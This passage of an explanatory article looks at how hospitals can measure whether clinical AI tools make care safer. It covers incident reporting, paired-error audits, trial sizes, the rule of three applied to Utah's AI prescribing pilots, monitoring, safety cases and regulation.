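An AI error appears in these counts only if somebody notices it and connects it with the tool. At the event that Healthcare Innovation covered, Nicoleta Economou, who leads the evaluation and governance of AI at Duke Health, said that patients and staff may not know when AI is influencing care. Ratwani added that staff who do notice a problem may blame something else. For example, a pharmacist who finds a false entry in a note sees the approving doctor's signature and has no reason to suspect the AI scribe that wrote the entry.

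The evidence may also be gone by the time anyone investigates. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, point out that investigators may lack the logs, not know which version of the model was running, or be unable to reproduce the output. Epic's summariser seldom gave the same summary twice, so running it again would not reliably show what the doctor had read.

Missed diagnoses are the hardest errors to count because nothing happens when the tool fails. A false alarm leads to a scan or biopsy, and somebody sees the normal result. If a tool misses a tumour, the record looks like a healthy patient's, and another hospital may make the diagnosis a year later. Few departments outside cancer screening have a registry that would reveal the miss. Incident reports therefore probably undercount errors of omission, even where these are the most common kind.

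ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, says that no central system for healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong output or how often it reaches patients. It surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures are shares of respondents, so they do not give an error rate per use. Because so many respondents were unsure whether they had seen an AI error, a low count of incidents would be weak evidence of safety.

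The number of AI incidents a hospital records depends on how often staff recognise AI's part in harm events. Suppose, for illustration, that AI contributes to 100 harm events in a hospital and the reporting system captures half of them, roughly the share that the US inspector general found for harm events in general. If staff recognise AI's part in one in five captured events, the hospital records ten AI incidents. If training raises that share to half, the hospital records 25 and appears two and a half times as dangerous, even though AI still contributes to the same number of harm events.

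### Reporting networks and case reviews

Some hospitals have started by adding a question about AI to their existing incident forms. Duke is introducing a flag for staff to use when an algorithm was involved, and reviewers who understand AI help examine these cases. MedStar has a similar mechanism, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because it depends on staff recognising the AI's role. He also wants hospitals to test their AI tools regularly, much as they already test prescribing software by entering unsafe orders for invented patients.

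A single hospital may see a rare failure only once, so pooling reports also helps. ECRI has run a free and confidential Problem Reporting Network for medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 it added a way to report AI errors, including those that staff caught in time. Its engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they also send manufacturers, hospitals and regulators the kind of warning that the operators of the Therac-25 lacked.

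The network had begun to receive reports about AI by November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI also had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in actual use, but its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable. He urged hospitals to decide in advance who has authority to take a failing device out of service. A reporting network can only make a fault known, so that decision affects how much more harm the fault does.

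Mui and colleagues propose a more detailed review inside each hospital, modelled on the morbidity and mortality conferences at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. After an error or near miss, staff would record what the AI was given, what it produced, what a safe answer would have been and what the clinician did. They would also keep the logs and the model version if these exist. A panel would then classify the event in four parts and make a named person responsible for the remedy.

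One of their examples concerns methotrexate, which arthritis patients normally take once a week and which can kill them if they take it daily.

| Part of the classification | Methotrexate example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The medication history is incomplete, and the only other evidence suggests daily doses |
| Mechanism | The AI trusts the wrong source and misses a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | The AI recommends an unsafe prescription, which the doctor may accept |
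| Corrective action | Software applies a fixed rule on how often the drug may be taken, and a pharmacist reviews high-risk refills |

Separating the trigger from the mechanism is useful because the same weakness could appear with another drug and another misleading document. The remedy is also sensible, but a fixed rule about methotrexate will not catch errors with other drugs. If the logs are missing, the panel would still review the case and treat their absence as a fault for the hospital to correct.

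Mui and colleagues have so far tried the method on five illustrative cases. Two of the four authors classified the cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Both had helped design the scheme, and the cases were short and tidy, so their agreement is a poor guide to how a hospital panel would handle a real incident with much of the evidence missing. Mui and colleagues call for testing across hospitals and AI systems.

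### From a reported failure to a rate

Audits and incident reports are most useful for discovering failure modes that nobody thought to test. The trial in the children's emergency department showed that clinicians who delete an LLM's invented details may not correct its abbreviation errors, which a hospital might well not have expected. A hospital can now run a few hundred notes with ambiguous abbreviations through its own tool and measure how often the tool gets them wrong and how often its doctors notice. One report of a failure is enough to justify such a test, even if the failure turns out to be rare.

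To calculate an incident rate, a hospital has to know how often clinicians used the tool. For TruDi, that would mean counting operations by software version and checking all of them for position errors, including errors that nobody reported. Proving that a tool is safe would require this kind of monitoring, along with other evidence.

Even a complete count of AI incidents would not show whether AI makes care safer on balance, because nobody files a report when a tool prevents an error. Suppose a prescribing tool causes five injuries a year and prevents 20. A hospital using it would have 15 fewer injuries a year than a similar hospital without it, but would report five more AI incidents.

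## What evidence would show that the combination is safer

The claim that AI improves patient safety is too vague to test, because some tool somewhere will always have helped someone. A hospital can test a narrower claim, such as this invented one:

*Among adults who come to our emergency department with chest pain, fewer die or suffer lasting harm within 30 days when doctors use version 4.2 of the tool than when they work as they do now. No group of patients named in advance is worse off by more than an agreed margin.*

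This claim would be false if harm stayed the same, or if it fell overall but rose by more than the allowed margin among patients over 80. The claim specifies a version of the tool because an update may behave differently. It specifies present care as the comparison because a tool could do better than a crowded department at night without doing better than a cardiologist. The margin is necessary because no study can rule out even one extra case of harm in a group.

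*AI as an intervention*, a paper on how to develop and validate clinical AI, recommends starting from the patient outcome and working backward to the model. Choosing the outcome before collecting data also prevents a hospital from later picking the one that makes the AI look best. The outcome has to include harm from false alarms, such as unnecessary procedures, to capture the net effect.

### Silent mode

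Silent mode is the cheapest test. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, it can reveal a tool's accuracy on incoming cases, technical reliability, speed, compatibility with the hospital's data and some of the ways it may fail. Old records can hide such problems. A model that relies on a blood test will do well on records in which every result is already filed, but it may do badly on a ward where the result arrives two hours after the decision.

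Silent mode also measures accuracy more cleanly than later monitoring, because clinicians cannot act on hidden alerts. For the same reason, it cannot show how the tool affects decisions or workload.

Hospitals have no agreed way to run silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in use, describes a 2026 survey by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for these trials and wide variation in how they are named and reported. The leader of a project to write such guidance wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

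### Auditing paired errors

Silent mode can show how often the AI is wrong, but not whether it is wrong on the same cases as the hospital's clinicians. Amoei and colleagues designed an audit to measure this before a hospital adopts an LLM:

1. A clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the AI's.
2. Evaluators give the same information to the AI, whose version stays fixed.
3. They score both answers against a standard they chose in advance.
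4. They sort the cases according to who was right.

In the example they work through, a hospital audits 1,000 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in

0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071

of cases, or about seven in 1,000. The audit found 15, which is 2.1 times as many. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, or about nine to 25 cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

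Amoei and colleagues want the hospital to set a limit for this overlap in advance, for example 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. Here the limit would be 8.6 cases. The whole confidence interval is above that, so the hospital would reject the tool.

That seems too strict, because the AI was right in 80 of the 95 cases that clinicians got wrong. Suppose another AI is wrong in 30% of cases, independently of the clinicians. It has no excess overlap, but it would correct only about 67 of the 95 errors and make about 271 errors where the clinician was right. An overlap limit alone would favour this worse tool. Amoei and colleagues would also reject it, because they require accuracy and want harm from AI-only errors to stay manageable. Excess overlap means that a hospital can't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong. The number of cases in each cell, and the harm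 those errors could do, are a better basis for deciding whether to adopt the tool.

Amoei and colleagues calculate that even a pair with independent errors would meet the limit in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. In the smaller audit, chance alone would produce about seven shared errors, but the whole confidence interval would lie below the limit only if the hospital found two or fewer. If the interval includes the limit, they advise the hospital to judge more cases or restrict the tool's use.

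Few hospitals could judge 20,000 cases against a reliable standard. Several could pool their cases, but Amoei and colleagues think overlap varies between hospitals with the task, the patients, the version and the way people work. A reasonable compromise would be a pooled estimate, with a smaller audit at each hospital to check for large departures from it. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has yet published such an audit of an LLM on its own cases.

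The audit also leaves out the AI's influence on the clinician, because the two work separately. It shows that the AI could correct 80 errors, but not how many of those corrections clinicians would accept. And it shows 60 cases in which the AI could mislead a clinician who was right, but not how often it would. Two invented groups of clinicians could get opposite results from the same tool:

| | Group that uses the AI well | Group that uses it badly |
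|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, of 80 | 40 (half) | 13 (16%) |
| New errors from following the AI, of 60 | 6 (10%) | 30 (half) |
| Total errors (95 unaided) | 61 | 112 |

The 16% is how often radiologists in the knee-scan study switched to the AI's right answer. The table still assumes that clinicians examine each case as carefully as before.

Amoei and colleagues therefore propose that the hospital repeat the audit with clinicians using the tool. For this stage, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for Alzheimer's scans, suggests recording changed decisions, review time, extra tests and errors with clinical consequences. The cases should include enough wrong AI output to measure how clinicians respond to it. Amoei and colleagues would also send every disagreement to an independent second clinician. In their example, that is 140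 of 1,000 cases, so a hospital would first need to find staff for these reviews.

### Randomised comparison of whole processes

Even the second audit counts wrong answers instead of injured patients. To find out whether patients are harmed less, researchers have to randomly assign patients, clinicians or wards to the old process or the new one. The other layers should be free to adapt as they would in ordinary use.

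Such trials need many patients because serious harm is uncommon. If p₁ is the share of patients harmed under the old process and p₂ the share harmed under the new one, the number needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall in harm from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives

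7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800 patients in each group

With groups of that size, researchers would expect 216 harmed patients under the old process and 162 under the new one. The difference is 54, and chance alone would typically move it up or down by about 19. A much smaller trial could easily miss a real improvement.

| Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Patients needed in each group |
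|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | 73,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.15% | 110,000 |

The number rises further if researchers randomise clinicians instead of patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The usual correction multiplies the total by

1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation

where the correlation measures how alike those patients' results are. With 94 patients per clinician, about the average in the Kenyan trial, even a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the requirement, to about 20,800 patients in each group.

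The claim about groups of patients is even harder to test. If 5% of patients have kidney failure, a trial with 10,800 patients in each arm would include 540 of them per arm, and about 11 of the 540 would come to harm under the old process. If the AI doubled their risk, the trial would have only about an even chance of detecting it. Researchers can't safely compensate by checking many groups, because with 20 separate groups and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%.

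Researchers can name in advance a few groups of patients for whom they have reason to expect problems, such as those on whom the AI did badly in the audit. For rare groups, they may have to rely on audits that deliberately include many such patients. A hospital can then say that harm fell overall and that it found no large increase in the groups it studied, but this doesn't prove that nobody is worse off.

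Trials of any kind are rare. HealthDay (2026) reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices and found that only 2.5% were linked to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

### The rule of three and Utah's acne pilot

To limit the risk from failures that nobody has imagined, and so cannot design a trial around, researchers can count how many patients have been treated using a tool without serious harm. If the true rate of failure is p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", if no failure has occurred in n patients, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence.

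The count can cover unknown failure modes because nobody has to name a failure in advance, but it only includes harm that someone notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical research, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. The rule also assumes that future patients will resemble past ones and that the tool won't change.

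The number of patients matters directly in a pilot now running in Utah, where the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI there to issue initial prescriptions for acne to adults. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

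The AI can choose only from approved skin treatments, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system must block or refer patients who are pregnant, have severe acne or meet any other "hard stop" condition. Physicians review less as the pilot proceeds. The patient numbers below come from ABC News.

| Stage | Physicians' review | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
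|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| Later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of cases each month, and every reported side effect | Depends on the number of patients |

To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Even with no failures in the first 500 patients, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 failures among the next 10,000 patients, though it may be far lower.

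The record will provide even less evidence about the AI working alone. In the first stage, two physicians can stop a bad prescription, so an absence of injuries would be partly due to them. If the 500 patients include the first 100, only 400 will have received prescriptions that nobody approved beforehand, and the limit for them is 0.75%.

The rate of missed hard stops has to be measured among the patients who should have been stopped. If only five of the first 100 patients are pregnant or otherwise excluded, and the AI stops all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the rule of three is too rough for numbers this small.) The state could learn much more by testing the system on several hundred invented patients who all meet a hard-stop condition.

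The agreement target is also imprecise. Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 89% to 98%. More importantly, the AI and the physicians can agree on a wrong diagnosis. If they all mistake another rash for acne, the case counts as a success. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may also agree too easily.

These limits are probably acceptable for mild acne because the drugs are well understood, most side effects are minor, and patients can message a physician at any time. The lack of a control group is a bigger weakness. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, who says AI matters most when it brings care to people who would otherwise go without. If so, to show that its patients do better, the pilot would have to follow a comparison group of people who are waiting for a dermatologist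 or treating themselves.

Drug researchers have met the same problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned to follow 1,250 patients given a painkiller. If none had liver problems, that would rule out a rate above 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems among these patients even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size. Acne patients will also have rashes and allergic reactions whether or not an AI chose their treatment.

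Utah has already tightened one of its other pilots in a way that fits the rule of three. Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 190 medications, according to Fortune (2026). The company could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, with the number of patients in the subgroup as n. If a group had no failures in 250 prescriptions, the upper bound on its failure rate would therefore be 1.2%. Under the old terms, some groups might have had almost no prescriptions.

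### Monitoring, updates and stopping rules

A tool that passes every test before use can still become less accurate over time, so the hospital has to decide in advance what to measure and when to act. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, advise hospitals to set safety thresholds before introducing a tool and to plan how to pause it and work without it. They also want a separate team to oversee the people who introduced it, which is sensible because those people have a stake in its success. AHRQ recommends comparing the tool's results in use with the vendor's figures and with the hospital's own earlier tests.

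It is hard to set a threshold for harm that detects real increases quickly without causing frequent false alarms. Suppose a ward treats 500 patients a month and ten of them normally come to harm. If the ward investigates whenever the count reaches 16, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 5% of months, and at least once in 45% of years. If the AI raises harm by half, the count will reach 16 in only 43% of months. The ward would have an 82% chance of noticing within three months, but about 15 extra patients would be harmed in that time.

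Monthly counts are therefore a reason to investigate, but they are too slow to be the only safeguard. Some single events, such as a recommendation to take methotrexate daily, should stop the tool at once. Under a Utah rule, a severe adverse event or critical system failure pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to physician review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours.

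Hospitals also have to track how often the AI and clinicians make errors on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues warn that a model can become more accurate on average but less useful to the clinicians who use it. Suppose an update to the AI in their 1,000-case example cuts its errors from 75 to 60 but raises the number it shares with clinicians from 15 to 30. The AI could then correct 65 of the clinicians' errors instead of 80. If clinicians used it as well as the better group in the earlier table, it would prevent a net of about 30 errors instead of 34.

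To recalculate the overlap, the hospital needs to know what clinicians would have decided without the AI, which it can't learn once they all see the AI's output first. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement first in every case. Recording it in a random sample of cases would be less work. The hospital could also hide the output in a small random share of low-risk cases, which would give it a permanent comparison group.

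After an update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and review the cases where their outputs differ. If the versions agree on 98% of 50,000 old cases, reviewers have 1,000 to check. A short period in silent mode would then show whether the new version works with current data. A larger change also needs a new audit, because clinicians may respond differently if the tool words or ranks its advice differently. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to make vendors disclose such changes, since a hospital cannot retest an update it does not know about.

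### Safety cases and legal requirements

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Britain, operators of offshore oil platforms have to write one. For the chest-pain tool, a hospital's safety case might begin like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works with this hospital's data | Silent mode | Accuracy far below the vendor's figures |
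| Clinicians make less harmful errors with it | Audit with clinicians using the tool | New errors outweigh the corrected ones |
| Patients come to less harm | Randomised comparison | Harm is no lower, or rises too much in a named group |
| Unknown failures are rare or limited | Rule of three, fixed rules, a way to work without the tool | A serious failure that no other layer could have stopped |
| The tool remains safe | Monitoring and retests | An update that nobody tested |

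The last column helps prevent the safety case from listing only favourable facts, and an empty cell in the middle column shows what the hospital still has to find out. But a safety case still depends on the judgment of the people who write and check it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A hospital team that has already bought an AI tool could easily make the same assumption.

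The law requires only some of this evidence. The main requirements in the United States, the European Union and England at the end of 2026 are as follows.

| | Before use | After introduction | Randomised comparison with existing care |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | For most AI devices, the maker shows that the product is similar enough to one already on sale | The maker reports serious events, and can have a plan for future updates authorised in advance | Not normally required |
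| EU AI Act | For AI in most medical devices, risk management, tests of accuracy and human oversight, in addition to medical device law | Monitoring by the maker and reports of serious incidents | Not required |
| NHS standards in England (DCB0129 and DCB0160) | The maker and the organisation using the tool each keep a log of hazards and write a safety case | Both update them as the system changes | Not required |

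The EU AI Act is the most explicit about automation bias. It requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices at the end of 2026. Awareness alone may not help much, given how physicians with 20 hours of AI training performed in the trial of planted errors.

England's standards come closest to evaluating the whole process, because they require a hospital to consider hazards in its own setting as well as those the manufacturer has found. They also make a named clinician responsible for this work. But a hospital can meet the standards without showing that patients are harmed less than before.

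In the United States, the largest gap is in tools that the FDA doesn't regulate. Joyce and colleagues note that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside its authority, and sometimes outside any federal regulation. An AI scribe may be one of these, even though a false entry could lead to common-cause failure.

It is unclear whether Utah's pilot needed federal review. The company's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the state lasts 12 months, is not an endorsement of the product and leaves federal law in force. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. Utah says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority, but this does not answer her question.

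### Can evidence keep up with the models?

Developers can object that a trial takes years and a hospital may replace a model within months, so the published results may apply to a version no longer in use. Trials are also expensive, and patients who could have benefited from the tool go without it while the hospital waits for results.

The objection about speed is strongest against a trial that freezes one version. Researchers can instead compare the old process with a new one in which each version must pass the retest before it replaces the last. The result then applies to how the hospital chooses and uses the tool. It would be less informative about any one version, and a sudden change in the technology could still make it obsolete. But much of what a trial measures, such as whether doctors have time to check a draft or respond to an alert, changes more slowly than the models do. Silent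 mode and a first audit may take only weeks.

The effect of delay on patients depends on whether the tool works. Suppose a group of hospitals treats 20,000 suitable patients a year, and 2.0% of them come to harm. If the AI would lower that rate to 1.5%, each year of delay means 100 more harmed patients than using it would, but if the AI would raise the rate to 2.5%, delay means 100 fewer.

A randomised trial of 21,600 patients would take these hospitals about 13 months. It would harm 54 more patients than giving everyone the better process, whichever that turned out to be. But hospitals that adopt a harmful tool without a trial may harm 100 extra patients a year for as long as they use it. Computer-aided detection was widely used on American mammograms for years before a large study found no sign that it helped.

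*Transforming sepsis management* raises a related ethical concern that a trial may withhold a warning that could have saved a patient. Withholding warnings would be wrong if researchers already knew that they helped, but until researchers know this, the warnings may be putting the patients who receive them at greater risk. Hospitals that cannot train every ward at once can also introduce the tool in a random order and use the wards still waiting as the comparison group, so nobody waits longer than they otherwise would.

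The more harm a mistake could do, the more evidence should be required before starting. Utah says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. It might reasonably let an acne app treat people who have no dermatologist nearby after a careful trial of a few hundred cases. A hospital that wants to remove its second reader of cancer scans would be giving up a working safeguard, and a missed cancer may not be discovered for years, so a few hundred cases without a known error should not be enough.
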